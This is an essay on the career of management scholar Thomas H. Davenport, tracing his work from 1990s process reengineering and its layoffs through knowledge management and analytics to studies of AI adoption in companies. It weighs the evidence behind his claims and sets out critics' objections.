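# Thomas H. Davenport: a career from process reengineering to business AI

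## Education, consulting research and process reengineering, 1976–1995

Thomas H. Davenport (born 1954) is an American management scholar, trained as a sociologist, who studies how companies use information technology. He first wrote about process reengineering, the redesign of a whole business process, usually around computers, rather than speeding up its separate steps. He then turned to knowledge management, with *Working Knowledge* (1998), and later to analytics, the use of data and statistics in business decisions, with *Competing on Analytics* (2007). Since the mid-2010s he has written mainly about artificial intelligence in companies.

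Davenport's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a BA in sociology from Trinity University in San Antonio, Texas (1976), and a doctorate in sociology from Harvard (1980). His dissertation, *Virtuous Pagans*, was a study of unreligious Americans. He spent a year at the University of Chicago as an assistant professor and as a study director at the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organisation. In 1981 he returned to Harvard as both a lecturer in sociology and a manager in the university's Office of Information Technology.

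Davenport moved into business in 1983. He was about to start an MBA at MIT when James Champy offered him a research and consulting job, according to the management writer Art Kleiner in strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*. Champy had co-founded the Index Group, a small information technology consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that later became CSC Index. Davenport stayed until 1988 as director of research. He then spent a year at Harvard Business School and a year running IT research at the consulting firm McKinsey. From 1990 to 1994 he was a partner at Ernst and Young and director of research at its Center for Business Innovation.

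A research director at a consulting firm studied one management problem at several companies at once, wrote up the findings for paying clients, and gave the firm's consultants ideas they could sell. Index did this research through PRISM, the Partnership for Research in Information Systems Management. It ran PRISM with Michael Hammer, a former MIT computer science professor whose own firm had offices in the same building. Companies paid for membership and received studies of problems they had in common.

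The arrangement gave access that few sociologists could have gained alone, and it meant that any finding could become a product. According to Kleiner, the Index researchers were studying office automation when they began to collect stories of companies that had redesigned their flow of work, and they saw that they could build a consulting practice around these stories. Hammer coined the name "reengineering" in 1987, and Index adopted it after rejecting "transformation" as too touchy-feely.

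### The 1990 paper with James Short

Davenport set out the idea with James Short, a researcher at MIT's Sloan School of Management, in *The New Industrial Engineering* (1990). The paper drew on research in nineteen companies, with detailed case studies of five. Its title alluded to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who had broken factory work into small tasks at the turn of the century and measured each one. Davenport and Short argued that computers had mostly sped up existing tasks in offices, and that few firms had gained much productivity from the money they spent.

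Davenport and Short's remedy was to change the unit of analysis to the business process, which they defined as a set of logically related tasks performed to achieve a defined business outcome. A process has a customer, inside or outside the firm, and normally crosses departmental boundaries. Examples include ordering goods from a supplier and paying an insurance claim. At one manufacturer they studied, nobody had ever measured the time from a customer's order to delivery. Sales, credit checking and shipping each believed it had optimised its own part, but the whole process was slow and unwieldy.

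Conventional practice was to work out what the business needed and then build a system to match. Davenport and Short wanted managers to ask both how technology could support a process and how the process might change given what technology could now do. For instance, a company whose engineers can exchange computer-aided designs over long distances may want to organise product development differently.

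Portland General Electric asked its supplier Westinghouse for help exchanging purchasing documents electronically. The Westinghouse team asked to look at the whole procurement process first. Electronic documents alone were expected to save about 10%. If most routine orders also bypassed the purchasing department, the time for a standard order could, in one case, fall from 15 days to half a day and its cost from almost $90 to $10.

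The paper boiled its advice down to five steps:

1. Develop a business vision and specific objectives for the process.
2. Identify the processes to redesign.
3. Understand and measure the existing process.
4. Identify what information technology could make possible.
5. Design the new process and try out a prototype.

Ford's accounts payable department is the clearest example of these steps, although Ford had made its changes without any such list. Its vision was to adopt the best practices of Japanese carmakers, including Mazda, which it partly owned. Ford had about 500 accounts payable clerks and Mazda had a handful, so accounts payable was the obvious process to redesign. Measuring the process meant tracing its paperwork. A clerk could pay a supplier only after matching the purchase order, the receiving dock's record and the supplier's invoice, and had to investigate every mismatch.

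Ford set what Davenport and Short call a "stretch" goal of doing away with invoices entirely. An information system that could confirm expected deliveries at the loading dock made this possible. In the new process, the arrival of the goods triggered payment, so staff no longer had to match invoices. Faster computers alone would have left that task in place. Ford eliminated three quarters of the jobs in the department.

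Davenport and Short already discussed artificial intelligence in the paper, in the form of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. American Express had built one, the "Authorizer's Assistant", from the knowledge of its best credit authorisers. Davenport and Short report that it reduced annual costs from credit losses by $7 million, the average authorisation time by 25% and improper denials of credit by 30%.

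They give a second case from Texas Instruments, where two industrial engineers built an expert system to help managers prepare requests for capital spending. One experienced employee reported that a request now took 40 minutes instead of nine hours. Only three of the first 50 request packages broke the company's guidelines, compared with an average of ten when prepared manually. These are the companies' own figures, and the paper does not explain how anyone separated the software's effect from that of the redesign around it. AI appears here much as it does in Davenport's later books, as one component of redesigned work.

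The most sweeping case was Rank Xerox U.K., which from 1987 reorganised itself around 18 broad processes and 145 detailed ones. Average delivery time fell from 33 days to 6, revenue began to grow by 20%, and jobs without direct customer contact fell from 1,100 to 800. Davenport and Short acknowledge that many other things in the company's markets were changing at the time, and that experience with this kind of redesign was limited.

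The paper won a prize that Davenport's CV calls the Edgar Schein Award in the list of articles and the Richard Beckhard Award in the list of honours. Beckhard is almost certainly right, because the journal's prize for articles on planned change is named after him, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The 2016 Richard Beckhard Memorial Prize* (2016) confirms. According to the Rotterdam business school RSM, Beckhard's MIT colleagues set up the prize when he retired in 1984. Schein was another MIT scholar, whom Davenport and Short thank in their acknowledgements.

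### Process Innovation and the blank sheet

Hammer published his own article in 1990, with the slogan "Don't automate, obliterate". In 1993, Davenport published *Process Innovation*, and Hammer and Champy published *Reengineering the Corporation*, which became the bestseller. Kellogg School of Management's *Business Process Reengineering* quotes Hammer and Champy's definition of reengineering as "the fundamental rethinking and radical redesign of business processes" for dramatic gains in performance.

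Both books advocated radical improvement directed from the top, and both advised considering technology before settling the design. They differed on how to treat the existing organisation. Hammer and Champy's short definition of reengineering was "starting over", and they advised companies to ignore what is and concentrate on what should be. Davenport and Short had also spoken of a clean slate, but they wanted companies to measure the old process first as a baseline and to learn from its problems and errors.

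Davenport also differed from Hammer and Champy on quality programmes, which improve work in small continuous steps. Hammer and Champy considered them fundamentally different from reengineering. Stoddard, Jarvenpaa and Littlejohn (1996) point out in *The Reality of Business Reengineering* that Davenport saw the two as related. He thought a company that failed at one would probably fail at the other. He was also more careful about technology. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* quotes him as saying that IT applied to process problems "can work miracles", but warning that it cannot do so alone.

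Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, gives the fullest comparison of how Hammer and Champy and Davenport treated the people doing the work. Hammer and Champy promised that reengineering would make jobs richer, but they recommended Taylorist devices such as replacing trained specialists with generalists and a computer system. Davenport promised less, acknowledging that technology could give workers more freedom or put them under tighter control. He wrote that companies should celebrate the human contribution to work, not eliminate it. Pruijt credits him for this but criticizes the human side of his argument as vague, whereas Davenport supported the cost and speed side with measurements and concrete cases such as Ford.

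### Layoffs and a retraction

According to his CV, Davenport briefed or advised more than 200 firms on process innovation or information management between 1991 and 1994. In 1993 Ernst and Young gave him an award for his work on reengineering. A 1994 survey by CSC Index, which sold reengineering services, found that 69% of US companies had some reengineering under way. Kleiner writes that reengineering supported a $50 billion consulting industry by then. Companies often had outside experts and technologists design the new processes, with instructions to cut the payroll, because staff reductions were the easiest result to measure.

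It is harder to say how much of the decade's downsizing reengineering caused. Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Reengineering Is Coming* reports that large US firms announced roughly 600,000 layoffs in 1993, and that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings (72%) took place at companies pursuing reengineering. If the Index survey is roughly right, a random list of companies would have included a similar share pursuing it.

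The promoters' own examples are better evidence. Bell Atlantic, one of Hammer and Champy's model cases, expected that its redesign would eventually have customers do the work themselves and cut labour costs by 93%. In a 1996 survey by Louis Harris & Associates, companies gave cutting costs as their main reason for reengineering. Davenport and Short had warned in 1990 that cutting costs was not a sufficient objective by itself.

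The turning point for Davenport came around 1994, when he was consulting at Pacific Bell, the Californian telephone company. The company announced that 10,000 people would lose their jobs through reengineering. Davenport told Kleiner that when it made the announcement, its new processes were still "nowhere near the point" at which anyone could work out how many people the work would need.

Stoddard and colleagues studied Pacific Bell's first reengineering project in detail, partly with money from Davenport's research centre at Ernst and Young. Their account makes his objection plausible. The project concerned orders for Centrex, a telephone service for businesses. Each order passed through 11 computer systems and 8 to 10 people, and took 5 to 15 days. In 1991 a team spent 60 days designing a replacement in which one "case manager", helped by an expert system, would handle 80% of orders from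 start to finish. The target was to cut internal costs by 75 to 80%.

By the end of 1993, five of the company's seven regions were running pilots. Where these regions could measure the cost of an order, they had cut it by 36 to 50%. Customers were pleased, but no region had reached the original goals. Two regions had kept the old job roles because of union issues, and much of the planned software was not ready. One regional manager credited 80% of the productivity gain to seating together the people who handled an order, and the rest to new technology. Stoddard and colleagues conclude that a company can design a process from scratch but has to implement it in its existing organisation.

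Davenport began to voice doubts about reengineering publicly in the same period. In *Reengineering*, Davenport and Stoddard (1994) listed seven myths about the subject and complained that the popular literature relied more on hype than on research or common sense. Davenport was harsher in "The Fad That Forgot People", published in October 1995 in the first issue of the business magazine *Fast Company*. He blamed an alliance of senior executives, large consultancies and computer vendors for what reengineering had become, and admitted that its advocates had neglected the people who would work in the new processes.

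Davenport did not retract the idea of the process itself. Pruijt quotes him as saying that reengineering had "a kernel of truth", which got lost over time. Hammer and Champy made similar apologies. Hammer told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

Davenport later said that the last thing he had imagined was people losing their jobs because of his ideas. This is hard to reconcile with his 1990 paper, which reported the loss of three quarters of a department's jobs at Ford as a success and listed job cuts at Rank Xerox among the signs of improvement. Eliminating a job does not always mean dismissing its holder, and the paper does not address what happened to the people who held these jobs.

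### Did 70% of projects fail?

Accounts of the backlash usually include the claim that 70% of reengineering projects failed. Kleiner goes further, writing that studies in the early 1990s established that 70% or more had made things worse. The figure traces back to *Reengineering the Corporation*. Hammer and Champy offer an "unscientific estimate" there that as many as 50 to 70% of organisations attempting reengineering "do not achieve the dramatic results they intended", in a passage reproduced in Entrepreneur's *Debunked*. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* recounts how Hammer disowned the popular reading of this estimate in a 1995 book.

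By then the figure was circulating independently of its source, and it spread from reengineering to organisational change of every kind. Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five published versions of the broader claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, complained that the editors of a journal's special issue had cited his 2011 paper to support the view that large changes tend to fail.

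So there is no known failure rate for reengineering. The original wording also sets an odd standard. Pacific Bell's Centrex project would count among the 70% because it missed its targets, even though it cut the cost of an order by a third to a half. There is some evidence that managers grew dissatisfied with the method. In surveys reported in Bain & Company's *What's Today's Special at the Consultants' Cafe*, satisfaction with reengineering fell to the bottom of the list of management tools in 1996 and 1997.

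### Lessons without a theory

Kleiner's deeper criticism is that the founders looked for companies whose practices seemed to work and summarized the lessons without asking why those practices should work and others should not. When executives reduced process redesign to job cuts, the founders could call mass layoffs wrong but, with no theory of what makes a process good, could not show that the layoffs would not work.

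Hammer replied that he too would have preferred a theory, but that it was too soon, because Newton had hundreds of years of observations to build on and process design had a few decades. Kleiner answered that theory-building also proceeds by trial and error, and that every field has to start somewhere. He admitted that he could not prove reengineering would have gone differently with a theory behind it.

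The criticism fits Davenport and Short fairly well. They did have some theory, that information technology lowers the cost of coordinating work between departments. But their support for the five steps was that they had seen most or all of them in successful companies. They reported no comparison with failing companies, which they would have needed to learn whether the steps made the difference. Davenport was disarming about how management ideas catch on. "Guys like me and Hammer just kind of throw this stuff against the wall," he told Kleiner. "Some of it sticks and some doesn't."

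## Knowledge management and analytics, 1994–2014

Davenport moved from Ernst and Young to the University of Texas at Austin in 1994 and ran its information management programme until 1998. He then held overlapping posts as a professor at Boston University until 2000 and a partner at Andersen Consulting (later Accenture) until 2003. At the firm, he directed a research centre called the Institute for Strategic Change.

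It is unclear when Davenport joined Babson College, the business school outside Boston that became his long-term base. His CV gives 1999, while Babson's *Babson Appoints Undheim, Davenport to Leadership Roles with Metropoulos Institute* gives 2004. Neither explains the difference, but he became director of research for Babson's executive courses in 2003, the year he left Accenture, so the later date may mark when Babson became his main job.

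### People before technology

Davenport had started on his next subject before reengineering fell out of favour. In *Information Politics* (1992), published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he, Robert Eccles and Laurence Prusak argued that information management technology had advanced faster than people's ability to agree on what information they needed and to share it. In *Saving IT's Soul* (1994), Davenport added that IT specialists often promised shared databases would bring departments together, but that this usually did not happen.

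He developed the argument in *Information Ecology* (1997), the subject of an interview and review in CAUSE/EFFECT's *Managing Knowledge* (1998). He wrote that the usual approach to information, to "invest in information technologies, period", did not work. He thought managers should start instead with how people create, distribute and use information, including the office politics around it. He wanted companies to employ staff to prune information, add context and choose the right medium. He told the interviewer that many companies' online repositories put the cafeteria menu at the same level as research and development, and that someone had to decide what mattered most.

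Davenport made his name in knowledge management with *Working Knowledge* (1998), which he wrote with Prusak, by then a consultant at IBM. They distinguished between data, information and knowledge. Data are records of events. When a driver fills up at a petrol station, the till records the time, the quantity and the price, but not why the driver chose that station. Data become information when someone makes them useful to a reader, for instance by comparing a month's sales across stations. Knowledge is information combined with experience, context, interpretation and reflection, so that a person can act on it. For example, a station manager might draw on the sales figures and years on the same road to recognise that a new rival is taking the morning trade.

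According to HRM Guide's *Data, Information and Knowledge*, Davenport and Prusak believed that companies that confused data, information and knowledge had spent large sums on knowledge management technology without useful results. A database can store sales figures, but a manager has to be willing to explain them. Davenport and Prusak therefore described a company as a market for knowledge, in which people need a reason to share what they know.

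Davenport summarised his advice to companies in a talk recorded in the University of Houston's *Working Knowledge & Knowledge Work* (1999). A company should begin in one area with clear business value and a problem it can solve quickly. It should collect material widely at first and organise it later. It should also support the informal networks through which people with common interests already help each other. To measure the results, it should count how many people use the system, then look for an improvement in the work, such as less time on hold for customers, and only then estimate its financial value. Davenport considered his old employer Ernst and Young a leader in the field, but told CAUSE/EFFECT that it had concentrated on "stocking the shelves with knowledge" and done less to get people to use it.

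Davenport was responding in all this to the neglect of people that he had admitted in 1995. Reengineering teams had seen workers mainly as people who did tasks that a better design could remove. But if much of a company's knowledge is in its employees' heads, a layoff also removes knowledge the company needs. Davenport told his Houston audience that companies lose knowledge too easily when they downsize, and that replacing it wastes their resources. He had also come to think that employees should have more say in designing their own work.

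The argument protects only employees whose knowledge the company values. It would have done little for Ford's accounts payable clerks, who were experts in matching invoices that Ford no longer wanted.

The evidence for knowledge management came from the same kind of research as Davenport's earlier work. In *Successful Knowledge Management Projects* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1998), Davenport, David De Long and Michael Beers studied 31 projects in 24 companies, judged 18 of them successful and listed what the successful projects had in common. Davenport said in Houston that most projects so far were small and confined to one function, and that none of them was "earth shaking".

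### Wilson's objection

T. D. Wilson (2002), an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The nonsense of 'knowledge management'* that the whole field rested on confusing knowledge with information. In his view, knowledge is what a person knows and exists only in the mind. Anything a person says, writes down or puts in a database is information, which organisations had been managing for decades.

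Wilson went through journal papers, consultancies' websites and business school courses, and found that most used "knowledge" as a synonym for "information". He replaced every "knowledge" with "information" in a passage by Stephen Denning, the former head of knowledge management at the World Bank, and could see no difference in meaning. Where "knowledge management" referred to something else, it was usually the management of work practices. One of Davenport's examples of knowledge management was a Microsoft project to identify and maintain the skills of its IT staff, which Wilson called a training programme. He also cited a Bain survey for 2000 in which only about 35% of 451 companies used knowledge management, which put it 19th out of 25 management tools.

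Wilson's objection is strong against the definition of knowledge, since Davenport, De Long and Beers had themselves called it "a high-value form of information" and admitted that the two could be hard to tell apart. The objection is weaker against their advice, because a company benefits when its engineers pass on what they have learned, whatever this is called. Wilson accepted that such sharing was possible, though very difficult. His harder question was why employees would share what they know if their jobs depend on knowing it, and he noted that British Airways had cut more than 7,000 jobs after the attacks of September 2001.

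Davenport had responded to this kind of criticism before Wilson published. In 1999 he and Don Marchand wrote a *Financial Times* article titled "Is Knowledge Management Just Good Information Management?", and in Houston he said that knowledge management was not a fad and that people had haggled too much over definitions. Prusak argued in 2001 that practitioners had developed knowledge management in response to real economic trends and that it was "not just a consultants' invention". Wilson answered that Prusak had produced no evidence for this. Prusak partly agreed with Wilson about the name, however. According to *PrusakConversation1*, a listener's notes on one of his talks, he called it a misnomer because nobody can manage knowledge the way they manage a budget.

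In 2008, Davenport, Prusak and Bruce Strong blamed the limited success of knowledge management on a focus "solely on technology at the expense of everything else", as Prism Legal's *the state of corporate km 2* (2008) reports. Davenport had been warning against this mistake since 1994.

### Rigour and relevance

Davenport's impatience with definitions was part of his longstanding criticism of academic research. He told CAUSE/EFFECT that universities produce a great deal of research that only other academics use. In 1999 *MIS Quarterly*, a leading journal on business information systems, published a debate on the problem. Benbasat and Zmud (1999) opened it in *Empirical research in information systems* by asking why most research in the field lacked relevance to practice.

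They recommended that researchers choose and present their work with practitioners in mind, which would have left the academic system much as it was. Benbasat and Zmud observed, for example, that professionals prefer short articles in everyday language, with more context and recommendations and less about methods.

Davenport and Lynne Markus, another information systems scholar, replied in "Rigor vs. Relevance Revisited". They agreed that there was a problem but thought the proposed solution did not go far enough. They wanted the field to model itself on medicine and law, where academics stay close to practising professionals, rather than on other business school subjects. They also wanted universities to value research that evaluates whether a practice works. They opposed the view that a young field must earn its standing through rigorous methods before it can make its results easier to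 read.

Lee (1999), in *Rigor and Relevance in MIS Research*, instead criticised Benbasat and Zmud for relying on positivism, the view that social research should follow the methods of natural science. He called for a broader idea of what makes research relevant.

Medicine is an awkward model for Davenport's own work. Medical researchers stay close to practice, but they also compare treated and untreated patients, and Davenport's best-known study had no such comparison.

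### Competing on Analytics

Davenport came to analytics through knowledge management. He tells the story in *The Rise of Strategic Analytics* (2009), an essay for INFORMS, the professional society of operations researchers. In the late 1990s he kept hearing that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large databases, would make people and hypotheses unnecessary. "Now I was trained as a sociologist, and I like humans," he wrote. He and Jeanne Harris, a researcher at Accenture, investigated whether highly analytical companies still employed a lot of smart people, and found that they did. The two published the result in 2001, "but nobody seemed to notice".

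In late 2004, the statistical software company SAS and the chipmaker Intel offered to support Davenport's research centre at Babson if he would study how companies used such software. He was not sure he would find much, but the centre needed the money.

*Competing on Analytics* (Davenport, 2006), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, built on his earlier work on processes. Davenport argued that companies in many industries sold similar products and used comparable technology, so the way they ran their business processes was one of the few remaining ways to stand out. An analytical competitor used data and statistics to get more out of every process. Like other companies, it knew what its customers wanted to buy, but it also knew what price they would pay and which of them were likely to leave.

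Davenport and two colleagues studied 32 organisations and classified 11 as full analytical competitors. A company qualified if its top management had announced that analytics was key to its strategy, it had several projects under way involving complex data and statistics, and it managed analytics across the whole enterprise. Davenport then reported that these companies shared three attributes: senior executives who championed analytics, widespread use of statistical modelling, and an enterprise-wide approach. These are almost the same as the selection criteria, so the finding was nearly guaranteed. The article's value is in its detail on how such companies worked.

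The hotel chain Marriott, for example, had spent some 20 years refining a system that calculated the best price for each room. Local managers could override the system when they knew something it could not predict, such as the arrival of Hurricane Katrina evacuees in Houston. Marriott then extended the approach to conference space and catering, and built models to estimate which frequent guests might switch to a competitor.

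To track progress, Marriott calculated its actual revenue as a percentage of what it would have earned at the optimal rates. The figure rose from 83% to 91%, which means almost 10% more revenue for a hotel with the same potential revenue. However, the optimum is an estimate from Marriott's own model.

Davenport and Harris expanded the article into a book, also called *Competing on Analytics*, in 2007. They described five stages that a company passes through. Davenport had placed 32 organisations in these stages, and InformationWeek's *When It Comes To Developing A Competitive Strategy* reported roughly how many were at each.

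| Stage | Use of analytics | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analytically impaired | Still struggling with the basics | A couple |
| 2. Localised analytics | Some departments run projects, with no strategic purpose | About six |
| 3. Analytical aspirations | Has the vision but a long way to go | About six |
| 4. Analytical companies | Clear intent and almost there | About six |
| 5. Analytical competitors | Strategy built on analytics | 11 |

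Moving up takes years. Barclays' British credit card and loans business spent five years on its plan. It had to combine data on 10 million cardholders, change how it set credit limits and controlled fraud, hire people with strong quantitative skills, and run many small tests to learn which offers attracted good customers. A manager at the delivery company UPS told Davenport that the company had collected customer data for six or seven years, but the data had become usable only in the last two or three.

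### Did analytics cause the success?

Davenport wrote that virtually all the aggressive analytical competitors were clear leaders in their fields, and that they attributed much of their success to data. Neither point shows that analytics made them leaders. A profitable company can afford more statisticians than a struggling one, and a chief executive who insists on evidence may also run the company well in other ways. Researchers would also have been less likely to notice a company that had spent heavily on analytics for no return.

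Davenport acknowledged in the INFORMS essay that his 32 companies were "not a random sample". The article named SAS and Intel as sponsors. Both had an interest in its findings, as did Cognos, another software vendor, which gave out free copies.

One of Davenport's own cases, the credit card company Capital One, illustrates a stronger kind of evidence. The company ran more than 30,000 experiments a year, varying interest rates, incentives and even the packaging of its mailings, so it could compare people who received different offers. Researchers cannot assign whole companies to use analytics or do without it, but they can compare large numbers of firms, including unsuccessful ones.

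The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Heekyung Kim studied data-based decision-making in *Strength in Numbers* (2011), using survey data on 179 large public companies. Firms that based their decisions on data had output and productivity 5 to 6% higher than their other investments and use of IT would predict. The economists also tested whether this was because productive firms had adopted the practice sooner, and concluded that it did not seem to be. Their study supports a weaker claim than Davenport's, because a gain of 5 or 6%, though valuable, would not by itself make a company dominate its industry.

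Surveys of executives are less useful here. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Big Data Analytics and the Path From Insights to Value* drew on a 2010 study with IBM to argue that organisations that adopt data-driven management are likely to become leading performers. The journal's follow-up, *Analytics: The Widening Divide*, reported a growing gap between the most analytical companies and the rest. In both, executives assessed their own companies, and IBM sells analytics software.

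### From analysts to data scientists

The article became the journal's best-selling reprint of 2006, and by 2009 publishers had translated the book into 14 languages. Davenport attributed this success less to his prose than to having "stumbled upon an important trend". Between 2007 and 2011 he spoke in a conference series on the subject held in 38 cities in eight countries. As a visiting professor at Harvard Business School in 2012–2013, he started an executive course on the subject.

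In 2009 he co-founded the International Institute for Analytics, a research and advisory firm for companies that use analytics. Its business was much like the one he had learned at Index, and he was the firm's director of research until 2017.

Davenport, Harris and Robert Morison wrote *Analytics at Work* (2010) for companies that wanted to make better decisions without building their whole strategy on analytics. They organised their advice under the acronym DELTA, for data, enterprise, leadership, targets and analysts. Targets matter because few companies can be analytical about everything. Davenport's examples in the INFORMS essay were the casino company Harrah's, which concentrated on customer loyalty, and the insurer Progressive, which concentrated on pricing risk. He thought executives usually needed an understanding of their industry, rather than more analytics, to choose a target.

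Two years later Davenport and D. J. Patil, who had built the data team at the networking site LinkedIn, published "Data Scientist: The Sexiest Job of the 21st Century". They used "data scientist" to mean someone who could both write code and find questions worth asking in large, messy data sets. Their main example was Jonathan Goldman, a physicist who joined LinkedIn in 2006 and began to predict which users might know each other. The company's engineers showed little interest. When he was allowed to test his suggestions in small advertisements on the site, users clicked on them unusually often, and LinkedIn turned the idea into its "People You May Know" feature. Goldman had used data to make something for customers, whereas the analysts in the 2006 article had mostly helped managers make decisions.

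Davenport made this difference part of a short history of the field in "Analytics 3.0", published in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2013. In Analytics 1.0, the age of business intelligence, analysts used a company's internal records mostly to report on what had happened. Analytics 2.0 began in the mid-2000s, when internet companies such as Google and LinkedIn hired data scientists to build products from very large and often unstructured data. In Analytics 3.0, established companies did the same. General Electric, for instance, used data from sensors in its turbines and jet engines to improve how it serviced them.

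The eras overlap despite their sequential numbering, and most companies continued to produce 1.0 reports after 2013. Davenport described the third era as a combination of the first two, and he later added a fourth for artificial intelligence. The scheme classifies companies but does not explain why only some of them moved from one era to the next.

Davenport had taken up analytics to show that companies still needed people to interpret their data. In Analytics 3.0 he described companies that moved decisions from people to software by building models into everyday operations, as UPS had done to plan its drivers' routes. He saw the same change in knowledge management. In a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* column, quoted by the education blogger bwatwood, he wrote that companies' knowledge projects had shifted towards building what people knew into "automated decision systems".

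## The move to artificial intelligence, 2014–2023

Davenport had been involved with artificial intelligence long before he made it his subject. He described American Express's expert system in 1990, and from 1996 to 1998 he sat on the board of Inference Corporation, a California company that sold expert-system software. In 2005 he and Jeanne Harris published "Automated Decision-Making Comes of Age", an article about software that makes business decisions automatically.

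Davenport returned to AI in the mid-2010s through analytics. Between 2016 and 2018 he gave a talk, "Four Eras of Analytics", in Cork, at Harvard and in Tampere. It added AI to the three eras in his 2013 article. Davenport and Harris also used the scheme to introduce the 2017 edition of *Competing on Analytics*. They wrote that analytics had changed little in its first thirty years and then passed through three new eras in ten years. They called the fourth era "the rise of autonomous analytics", as quoted in a 2017 blog review, *Competing On AI*. In this era, software would improve its own models and act on the results with less help from analysts.

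In *From analytics to artificial intelligence* (2018), Davenport argued that a company already good at analytics has a "running start" in AI because many AI systems rest on statistics. This holds for machine learning. A bank that uses regression to predict which borrowers will default already has the data, the staff and a use for the prediction, and it can keep all three if it switches to a neural network.

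The view fits other kinds of AI less well, and Davenport acknowledged that some methods do not come from analytics. In his study of company projects that year, the largest group used software that followed fixed rules, for which statisticians are little help. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind image and speech recognition, is statistical, but it is hard to explain how it reaches a result, which is a problem for a bank whose regulator wants reasons.

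The scheme also includes little about employment. If software acts on its own predictions, a company may need fewer of the smart people Davenport had found in highly analytical companies.

### The case for augmentation

Davenport and Julia Kirby, an editor at *Harvard Business Review*, addressed that problem in the article "Beyond Automation" (2015) and the book *Only Humans Need Apply* (2016). Two Oxford researchers had already estimated in 2013 that AI could automate 47% of US jobs, and in 2015 the writers Jerry Kaplan and Martin Ford each published a book about machines displacing workers.

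Davenport and Kirby agreed that automation now threatened professionals too. *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a talk in which Davenport divided automation into three eras. He said machines had first taken over exhausting physical work, then routine office and service work, and were now starting to take over the work of lawyers, teachers and doctors.

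Davenport and Kirby's case for augmentation began with the difference between a task and a job. A lawyer's job includes searching documents, advising clients and negotiating, so software that does the searching leaves the lawyer more time for the rest. They argued that companies would also do better with augmentation, because rivals can match the efficiency a company gains from automation, whereas skilled people with good machines can make the company distinctive. Davenport had made much the same argument for analytics in 2006.

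A company may need fewer people even if software takes over only some of the tasks in each job. Davenport told his MIT audience that losses would come at the margins, with perhaps eight lawyers where there had been ten. Across a whole profession, that would be a fifth of the jobs, though the loss would be smaller if cheaper legal work led clients to buy more of it.

Most of the book is advice to individual workers, who could stay useful in five ways:

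- **Step in:** learn how the software works and correct it. An insurance underwriter might know which kinds of application it misjudges, for instance.
- **Step up:** decide where the organisation should use AI. Vijay Mehrotra, who reviewed the book in INFORMS's *‘Steps’ to analytics success* (2016), suggested Craig Brabec, who had run analytics at the machinery maker Caterpillar.
- **Step aside:** do work that relies on human strengths. Electronic Design's *Consider robots your team members in a relay race* gives Davenport and Kirby's example of Jonathan Ive, Apple's chief designer, who could not download his taste into a computer.
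- **Step narrowly:** specialise in something too small to be worth automating. Mehrotra's example was a Midwestern law firm that led the world in cases about garage door openers.
- **Step forward:** build the next systems or put them into use, as Zahir Balaporia did at the trucking company Schneider National.

These openings differ greatly in how many workers they can take. Mehrotra noted that stepping up leads to big jobs but few of them, and a narrow speciality can by definition support only a few people. Davenport and Kirby expected most workers to step in.

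Davenport reviewed the book a decade later in *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation*. He judged its main argument correct "at least for a decade", because augmentation had been far more common than automation. He also thought he and Kirby had been right about stepping in and about stepping aside becoming harder as AI improved. He thought they had probably been wrong to recommend stepping narrowly, because automating part of almost any job had turned out to be neither difficult nor expensive. He added that the book "didn't sell terribly well", which he attributed to readers preferring scary books to reassuring ones.

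Mehrotra was less optimistic than the book. He pointed to its example of an insurance executive who wanted to automate claims processing because lower labour costs would please Wall Street, and he thought this attitude was typical. This is a serious difficulty because executives have to choose augmentation, and they can book the savings from a smaller payroll sooner than any gain from more distinctive staff.

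In *Just How Smart Are Smart Machines?*, Davenport and Kirby reported that managers did not expect machines to displace knowledge workers soon. But augmentation takes preparation, and Davenport and the Spanish computer scientist Senén Barro wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review's *People and Machines* (2019) that they knew of very few companies that had begun significant job redesign or retraining.

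### A study of 152 projects

Davenport's broadest evidence on AI came from 152 projects in almost as many companies. He published the results with Rajeev Ronanki, a principal at Deloitte Consulting, in *Artificial Intelligence for the Real World* (2018). The article opens with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which began a project in 2013 to recommend cancer treatments with IBM's Watson system. The project had cost more than $62 million when the hospital put it on hold in 2017, and the system had not yet been used on patients. Meanwhile, the hospital's IT department had used AI for simpler jobs, such as identifying patients who needed help with their bills. Those projects improved patient satisfaction and the hospital's finances.

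Davenport and Ronanki sorted the projects by what the company wanted from them.

| Kind of project | Number | Typical use | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process automation | 71 (47%) | Copying data between office systems | Cheapest and easiest, usually with a quick return |
| Cognitive insight | 57 (38%) | Predicting purchases or detecting fraud | Large savings in some companies |
| Cognitive engagement | 24 (16%) | Answering questions from staff or customers | Immature, so companies used it mostly with their own staff |

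The process automation projects used "robots", which are programs on a server that read and enter data in several systems as a clerk would. In a trial at NASA, such software completed 86% of human resources transactions without human intervention. Cognitive insight meant machine learning, which Davenport and Ronanki called "analytics on steroids". General Electric used it to match supplier records across its business units and saved $80 million in the first year by removing duplication and negotiating contracts centrally. Cognitive engagement covered chatbots and similar systems. Facebook found that its Messenger chatbots needed human help with 70% of requests.

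Davenport and Ronanki concluded that highly ambitious "moon shots" were less likely to succeed than modest improvements to business processes. This is plausible, but they gave no success rates for either group and did not explain how they judged success. The categories were not fixed either. In an earlier summary by MIT Sloan Management Review, which covered 160 projects, just under 10% were in cognitive engagement, compared with 16% in the published article.

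They also warned, much as Davenport had in 1990, against automating a process without redesigning it. Their model was an advice service at the investment company Vanguard. Software built and rebalanced clients' portfolios, while human advisers answered questions and kept clients from abandoning their plans in a panic. The service attracted more than $80 billion, cost less than purely human advice and satisfied its customers.

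Davenport and Ronanki were reassuring about jobs, writing that "most workers have little to fear at this point." Only a few of the 71 process automation projects had reduced a company's headcount. In a Deloitte survey of 250 executives, 22% named staff cuts as a main benefit of AI, while 51% named better products.

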